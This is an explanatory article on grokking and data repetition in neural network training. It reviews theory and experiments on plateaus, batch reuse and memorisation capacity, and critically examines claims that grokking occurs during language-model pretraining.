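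With an information exponent of k, the average gradient pulls the weights towards the hidden direction with a strength proportional to m^(k−1). The same kind of equation produced the plateau in sparse parity. If k is 3 and m is 0.014, m^(k−1) is about 0.0002, and random variation between examples easily obscures such a weak pull. For single-pass gradient descent with one example per step, the number of steps needed to find the direction grows as d when k is 1, d log d when k is 2, and d^(k−1) when k is larger. In the example with d = 5,000 and k = 3, that is on the order of 25 million steps.

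The leap exponent extends this idea to targets with several hidden directions. In z₁ + z₁z₂, the network can find the first direction from the term z₁ alone. The second then has a direct effect on the label that gradient descent can follow, so the leap exponent is 1. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the last two directions affect the label only in combination, even after the network has found the first. The network has to find both together, so the leap exponent is 2 and the plateau is longer.

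### How a second use escapes the limit

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that two gradient steps on the same large batch can find directions that a few steps on fresh batches cannot. A simplified version of their argument follows one neuron through both steps.

The first step adds a small multiple of each input in the batch to the neuron's weights, scaled by that input's label. For the target y = x³ − 3x, these additions give the weights no useful overlap with the hidden direction. But they shift the neuron's response h to each example in the batch by about cy, where c depends on the learning rate and the neuron's earlier response, but not on x. For a new example, the additions only add noise to the response.

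In the second step, the gradient weights each example by y times the slope φ′ of the neuron's activation function. If the examples are the same as before, this weight is approximately

y φ′(h + cy) ≈ y φ′(h) + c y² φ″(h) + ½c² y³ φ‴(h)

The first term has no correlation with x, as before, and neither does the second, because y² is the same for x and −x. The third term is correlated with x, since the average of xy³ for this target is 324, so the second step moves the weights towards the hidden direction. In simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples per batch, reusing one batch produced a clear overlap after two steps, while fresh batches of the same size produced none.

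The shift cy is a slight form of memorisation, similar to the small generalisation gap that opens after any single gradient step. Single-pass training also creates this shift, but never returns to the example to make use of it. In this setting, a little memorisation therefore helps a network find the rule when examples are repeated.

#### Targets that reuse does not help

The mechanism lets the network use y³, or some other function of the label, in place of y. It fails for a target such as x⁴ − 6x² + 3, which gives x and −x the same label. Every function of that label is also the same for both, so none is linearly correlated with x. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for such targets, no fixed number of steps on a reused batch finds the direction, however large d is.

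*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyses training that takes two steps in a row on each example. This method finds the direction for any polynomial target, including symmetric ones, with around d(log d)² examples. Sparse parity remains hard because its labels are only +1 and −1, so transforming them, for example by cubing, adds no information.

The need for repetition also depends on the loss. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, point out that a single pass with a modified loss achieves the same gain as using each example twice. In the example above, a network could train on y³ from the start, using each example only once. The researchers also looked for an advantage from reusing the whole dataset many times. When the target was x², they found none for a standard loss and training method. When they capped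 x² at a maximum value, full reuse needed a number of examples proportional to d, while a single pass needed d log d.

### Small samples and unbalanced layers

This theory cannot explain everything that Charton and Kempe found, because smaller datasets can speed up learning even when the number of repeats is equal. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) used the entire dataset at every step, so each example was used once per step regardless of dataset size. On parity with 20 inputs, six of them relevant, a network trained on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs needed more than 2,000. Each step on the smaller set also processed 64 times fewer examples, so training to convergence took at least 85 times less computation.

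They attribute the difference to the relative size of a network's layers. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but its gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start small. In a small sample, chance correlations between inputs and labels make the second layer grow faster, which then speeds up learning in the first layer. In their simplified model with d inputs and N examples, these correlations are about 1/√N, compared with 1/d for the true signal. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.03 against 0.01.

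If this is right, the labels in the small sample do not need to be correct. Liu, Goel and colleagues trained networks briefly on a small set with random labels, then switched to the full set with true labels. These networks learned about as quickly as those that had started on small sets with correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the rule and can only be memorised, so in this experiment early memorisation helped later generalisation.

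On the tasks tested, repeating examples mostly compensates for a poorly scaled network. On parity, shrinking the first layer's starting weights and enlarging those of later layers closed the gap with small-dataset training, and using a separate learning rate for each layer greatly reduced it. In transformers, adjusting the attention weights narrowed the gap but did not always close it.

It is unclear how far this explains two-set training. Liu, Goel and colleagues got their speedup by training on a small set first and then a larger one, so every early batch came from the small set. Charton and Kempe alternated between batches from the two sets, and their models failed to learn. The two experiments differed in timing, mixing and task.

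### Repetition and slow attention

Repetition can also shorten the attention plateau that Zucchet and colleagues analysed. The plateau occurs because the network has to learn both where to attend and what function to apply to the relevant vector, and neither can improve much without the other.

In one form of repetition, the relevant vector appears B times within a sequence. Evenly spread attention then gives it B times as much weight from the start. In the simple model, with sequences of L vectors that each contain d numbers, the length of the plateau was

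1.51 × L^0.99 × d^0.49 ÷ B^0.99

so doubling the repeats halves the plateau. In a two-layer transformer, the exponent for B was −0.80, so doubling the repeats shortened the plateau by about 43%.

The other form of repetition occurs across samples. With probability p, the relevant vector is one particular vector that recurs throughout training. The network learns the function for that vector first, which improves its attention, and better attention then helps it to learn the function for all the others. The plateau in the simple model was roughly proportional to

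L√d ÷ √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With 64 numbers per vector, a p of 0.1 shortens the plateau by about a sixth, and a p of 0.5 cuts it to about a quarter of its original length. The plateau is also shorter on test data without the recurring vector. The advantage is temporary, because less varied data slow learning in the long run.

Repetition within a sequence and repetition across samples can both occur in single-pass training, because neither requires an exact repeat of a whole training sequence. Both also helped in a task that induction heads can solve, where the network sees pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. The ability emerged up to four times as fast with repetition within the sequence, and up to twice as fast with repetition across samples.

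Too much repetition led the network to learn shortcuts. If the same pair appears several times in a sequence, the network can output the most frequent answer. With heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise only late in training, which Zucchet and colleagues compare to grokking. They suggest that the network eventually learned the general method from the few training sequences without repeats. Repetition can therefore speed up or delay the jump in accuracy on the same task, depending on how much there is.

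### The fastest dataset size

Studies of the critical dataset size measure how much data a network needs to generalise at all. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) asked which size above that threshold leads to generalisation in the fewest training steps. In their main task, which comes from genetics, the network receives two five-letter strings and has to produce a 6 × 6 table of scores for aligning them. An answer counts only if the whole table is correct. They trained small transformers on between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs, for up to 50,000 steps.

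Models generalised fastest when the dataset was of intermediate size. With smaller datasets they generalised late or not at all, and with larger ones they still generalised but took more steps. The best size depended on the depth of the network and the batch size. Larger datasets did not slow learning on three-digit multiplication, but they did on multiplication with written-out intermediate steps.

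So and colleagues suggest that more examples help a network find the rule, but also give it more individual details to fit. To test this, they added four random bits, which the network could only memorise, to every answer. With larger datasets, the network learned the tables before these four bits, even though the tables were much longer. This shows that rule learning and memorisation can proceed at different speeds in one network, but it doesn't show that memorisation caused the slowdown.

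A second set of experiments, like the work of Liu, Goel and colleagues, suggests that chance patterns in a small sample help a network learn. The network had to predict successive rows of 0s and 1s, in which each new digit is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above is 1. Neither neighbour is informative alone, but in a small random sample one may correlate slightly with the answer. With 2,000 examples, removing these correlations from the first new row made the network slower to fit its training data. Training on rows with unusually many 1s, which creates similar correlations, made the network generalise faster to ordinary rows.

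This result is about the number of training steps, not final accuracy. Larger datasets needed fewer passes through the data, as expected. The averages leave out runs that never reached the required accuracy, so they do not show how reliably runs at each dataset size reach it. All of these runs repeated their data, making about 80 passes through even the largest dataset, so the slowdown does not show how long single-pass training would take.

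### Repetition in fine-tuning

Repetition can also help larger networks. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on worked examples of reasoning. After 128 passes over 400 examples, the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than after one pass over 51,200 examples. Both runs used the same number of updates, and the researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit the single pass.

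Scores improved as the model memorised its training examples and levelled off once it predicted nearly every training token correctly. Meanwhile, the loss on unseen examples kept rising. The gains came during memorisation, whereas in grokking they come long after it.

Part of the gain came from models finishing more of their answers within the length limit, 89% after 32 passes compared with 24% after one. Repetition may therefore have taught the models when to stop as much as how to reason. Kopiczko and colleagues looked for the cause of the advantage but left it as an open problem.

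### Why repetition does not divide the two phenomena

Grokking needs repeated examples, but emergence is not limited to single-pass training. Sudden gains without a delay occur both with and without repeated examples, and on multiplication modulo 67 they occurred only with repeats. A jump in a run that repeated its data is therefore not necessarily grokking. Comparing the loss on used and unused examples is a better way to tell.

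Using each example a few times can shorten a plateau, while using a small set many times can lead to memorisation, followed by late generalisation or none. No single number of uses separates these outcomes. Twelve were enough for some models to learn multiplication modulo 67, ten were enough for most of the small eigenvalue models to start overfitting, and 128 still helped Olmo3-7B.

We don't yet know whether repetition changes what a network can learn or only how soon it learns in the most striking case, multiplication modulo 67. The single-pass models had not learned this task after 2 billion examples, but might have later. Liu, Goel and colleagues did not test it. If rescaling the layers let a network learn the task from single-use examples, repetition would be one of several ways to shorten the plateau. If no such adjustment worked, exact repeats would be providing something that new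 examples do not.

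## Whether grokking occurs in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Training usually makes close to a single pass through this text, so the ordinary training curve cannot show a delay between fitting examples and generalising. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) nevertheless report in *Grokking in Pretraining?* that grokking occurs during pretraining. They studied OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, and found that its loss on groups of training texts levelled off long before the model could answer related benchmark questions.

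The first version of *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) described OLMoE's training as "one-pass", and later versions changed this to "near single-pass". OLMoE's developers trained it on about five trillion tokens, roughly 1.3 passes through its data. This is far less repetition than in any standard grokking experiment.

### How the OLMoE study worked

Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The first came from step 5,000 and the others followed about every 120,000 steps, up to step 1,100,000. The study covered mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain, it used a benchmark of test questions and 10,000 text samples from OLMoE's training data.

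A training sample counts as memorised from step t if, at that checkpoint and every later one, its loss is below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its final value. The study measured generalisation by accuracy on the benchmarks. Because a pretrained model is poor at following instructions, each checkpoint was first lightly fine-tuned by training a small number of added weights. A question counts as learned from the step after which the model gets it wrong at most once.

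They then grouped the training samples by the step at which the model memorised them, and the questions by the step at which it learned them. An algorithm matched each training group with one test group, making the texts in the matched groups as similar as possible overall. The delay is the time between the two steps. They show four pairs from mathematics:

| Training text memorised from step | Matched questions learned from step | Delay in steps |
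|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different groups of data go through it at different times. They also conclude that the model takes longer to generalise from text that it memorises later. The evidence for that trend is weak, because the checkpoints are so far apart that the delays span only one, three, three and four intervals.

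### Delays created by the grouping

The curves have this shape largely because of how the groups were chosen. A training group contains only samples whose loss stays flat after a given step, so its average loss must also stay flat after that step. A test group contains only questions that the model starts to answer reliably at a given step, so its average accuracy must jump at that step.

Such a jump would appear even if the model had learned nothing. Suppose it had a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly at every checkpoint. It would get about 62 of them wrong at step 735,000 and right at the last three checkpoints. Accuracy on those 62 questions would jump to 100% at step 855,000.

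The matching causes another problem. If each of the nine checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 980,000 has a training group and a test group, the delays across all nine pairs must average zero, because the training and test groups cover the same nine steps. The four delays in the table add up to 1,340,000 steps, so the other five would have to average about −268,000 steps. That would mean that, on average, the model learned the questions in those pairs before it memorised the matching text.

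The average could be somewhat above zero if the two sets of steps differ, for instance if the model learned no questions as early as step 5,000. Li and colleagues concentrate on text memorised early because more checkpoints remain to study afterwards. But the groups memorised early are also the most likely to be matched with questions learned later, whether or not the two are related.

### Low loss on text the model has not read

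The loss threshold is also much looser than the word "memorised" suggests. An appendix to the study's preprint, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, reports results for thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and at 1.5, about 22%. By contrast, a network that groks modular addition gives its training answers a probability close to 100% before it generalises.

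Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the samples would count as memorised before the final checkpoint. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, a threshold chosen this way could select a similar share from a collection the model had never read, and the study does not check whether it would.

By step 5,000, OLMoE had trained on only about 0.5% of its data. If the data came in random order, the model had yet to train on nearly all the text in the first group when that text began to count as memorised. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on later data can converge before the model reaches it. They attribute this to "interpolation or composition of learned data", not overfitting, and note that earlier work might have called it generalisation.

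Predicting new text of a familiar kind counts as generalisation under the definition of grokking used for modular addition, since the model does well on examples it has not trained on. The study therefore compares this kind of generalisation with another, answering benchmark questions. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of mathematical writing without being able to solve the problems, so it is unsurprising if it learns to solve them later.

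A more direct test would be to compare each checkpoint's loss on texts the model has already been trained on with its loss on similar texts from later in the run, and look for a large gap that eventually closes.

### Changes in routing

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues used the router's choices to look for changes inside the model while the loss was flat.

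Their first measure is pathway distance. For each text, they list the most heavily used experts in each layer until these account for 70% of the routing weight. The distance between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text's full list into the other's. Their second measure, pathway consistency, is how smoothly the experts used for a single text change from one layer to the next.

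Early in training, most texts took nearly the same route through the model's experts. The routes then diverged, but within each domain they became more similar again after the loss had levelled off. The routes for mathematical texts and code did not become more similar to each other, so the change within domains was not simply a general shift in how the model used its experts.

Both measures followed benchmark accuracy more closely than the loss did:

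| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Organic chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

(These are correlations with accuracy. The printed formula for consistency gives higher values to more erratic routes, so the table presumably uses the reverse.)

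The correlations include only checkpoints from after accuracy began its sustained rise. Judging by the accompanying rank correlations, that left about four to six checkpoints per domain. With so few points, anything that drifts steadily during training, even the step number, will correlate strongly with rising accuracy.

Li and colleagues found similar correlations in a much smaller model, with 55 million parameters, which they tested without fine-tuning. It trained on 25 billion tokens from OpenWebText, which contains about nine billion, so training made nearly three passes over the data.

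They also prove that simpler routing gives a tighter bound on the error of a one-layer model. But the proof keeps the router fixed and assumes lazy training, so it does not explain why routing changes during pretraining.

The two measures may still be a convenient way to monitor a model, because they need only training text. But gradual internal change while the loss is flat can also occur without grokking. Attention changed in a similar way during the plateaus that Gopalani and Hu studied, where every example was new.

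### A comparison of exposed and unexposed phrases

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to the OLMoE study. The fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the improvements came from pretraining, and the study has no validation set to compare with its training data. They designed an experiment that avoids both problems.

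One study trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 2,000 steps. It tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

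For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues found the shortest phrases that show the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase appears word for word in the training text. The lag is the time between accuracy reaching 80% on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed pairs.

Six of the benchmark's 67 datasets were suitable for the test, and five showed a lag of 100 to 900 steps in most or all of the runs with the 60-million-parameter model. In the sixth, the two groups reached 80% at the same checkpoint. As a check that the lags were not accidental, the pairs were divided at random into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. Random groups rarely produced lags as long.

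This is closer to a test for grokking than the OLMoE study, because Muckatira and colleagues measure the same ability in both groups and need no fine-tuning. But exposed and unexposed phrases probably differ in other ways. A phrase that appears in 200 million tokens probably consists of common words, which a model learns sooner, so the model might handle "this book" before "this sketch" without remembering either phrase. Matching the groups for word frequency would control for this, which random grouping does not.

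The definition of exposure covers the whole run, so a phrase counts as exposed even if it first appears in training after the group has passed 80%. Scoring 80% on a choice between two sentences is also well short of the nearly perfect fit that precedes grokking. The experiment provides some evidence that exact phrases help early in training, but it does not show that the model memorised them before learning the grammar.

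### How much a language model can store

The argument about memorisation would be easier to settle with a measure that separates memorisation from generalisation. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on compression. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. The paper defines unintended memorisation as the number of bits a model saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data source. If encoding a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 70 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 30 bits about the passage.

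Random text contains no patterns to learn, so a model can compress it only by memorising it. Morris and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

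The limit depends on the network and the data. Song and Ye used the same method to estimate a limit of 0.785 bits per parameter in small arithmetic transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on artificial facts.

Morris and colleagues found that, on real text, test loss was worst when the amount of data was close to the model's capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. They say "grokking" begins at this point. But they compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, so their result shows a form of double descent, not grokking.

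OLMoE would have passed this point very early. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 25 billion bits. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to 2.9 bits per token, so the model could perfectly memorise about nine billion tokens of such text. That is about 0.2% of the run's five trillion tokens, and the model would have trained on that many by about step 2,000, before the first checkpoint in the OLMoE study. The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models without mixture-of-experts layers, but OLMoE's capacity would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion. Most of the low loss that Li and colleagues count as memorisation must therefore come from patterns that many texts share.

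#### Recalling text after one reading

The capacity figures are also upper limits that models reach only after many repeats. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model trained about 256 times on each of eight million random sequences had memorised only a little over half as much as the same model did with smaller datasets. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work in which the number of facts a model stores grows with the number of passes through the data. A model trained on a text only once would normally retain much less than its capacity allows.

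Exact recall shows the same pattern. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from the training data, then gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models could continue it word for word. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage, but those trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. Reproducing a training passage therefore doesn't prove that a model memorised it, since a model can complete a predictable passage without having seen it.

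Another test uses a model's loss to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues used experiments on small models to derive a formula for how well this works, then checked it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they chose dataset sizes for which the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

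The formula predicts that the test fails for average texts when a model has trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter. OLMoE trained on about 700. If the prediction holds for OLMoE, its losses on texts it trained on and texts it didn't are too similar to tell apart, so there is no large generalisation gap for grokking to close. This agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' results for early training batches, but not for some later ones. Text repeated many times in the training data can be an exception.

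### Critical dataset size with real language

Grokking occurs with real language when researchers deliberately create the conditions for it. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative. They multiplied the usual starting weights by ten, used a weight decay of 0.01 and switched off dropout. The network soon classified nearly all its training reviews correctly, but its test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, when it jumped to about 87%. If the run used all 21,072 training reviews, it had passed through the data roughly 2,100 times by then.

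Accuracy changed more gradually around the critical dataset size with reviews than with modular addition. In the addition experiments, 1,500 training pairs gave a test accuracy below 50%, while about 2,000 gave 100%. With film reviews, accuracy rose from about 67% below the critical size to about 80% above it. With Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Generalisation clearly lagged behind memorisation with that smaller set, but the two happened together with larger ones.

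Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transition is smoother because the datasets are larger and language needs more complicated representations. Another possible reason is that partial knowledge helps in classifying reviews. A network that has learned only that "awful" signals a bad review will do better than chance, whereas part of an algorithm for modular addition may not help at all.

They also found that larger networks needed more data to generalise. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in modular addition. The two studies used different tasks, architectures and starting weights, so it is unclear what caused the disagreement.

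Zhu and colleagues conjecture that grokking also happens in large language models, but too quickly to notice because there is so much data. Their experiments do not test this. They produced the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing by using large starting weights, which favour lazy training, and thousands of passes over the data. An ordinary learning process would also show no delay with more data.

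Later work suggests that training a model until it groks has little value when data are plentiful. In experiments on combining facts, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that models with enough suitable examples do as well when training stops once they fit the training set as when it continues until they grok. The longer training may be necessary when examples are scarce.

### Many abilities, many transitions

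Nanda warns that grokking can be a misleading picture of how language models learn, because it occurs only under narrow conditions. In the comments under his article with Lieberum, a reader suggested training a model repeatedly on a small part of its data until it groks, and then once on the rest. Nanda replied that no single amount of data would produce general grokking on a realistic task, because each circuit would need a different amount.

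He similarly thinks reasoning is plausibly a mixture of many circuits that each form suddenly at a different time, so it is unlikely to be grokked all at once. This could also explain why OLMoE's abilities improved at different times. Each circuit could form once the model had trained enough on the relevant patterns, without first memorising any particular text.
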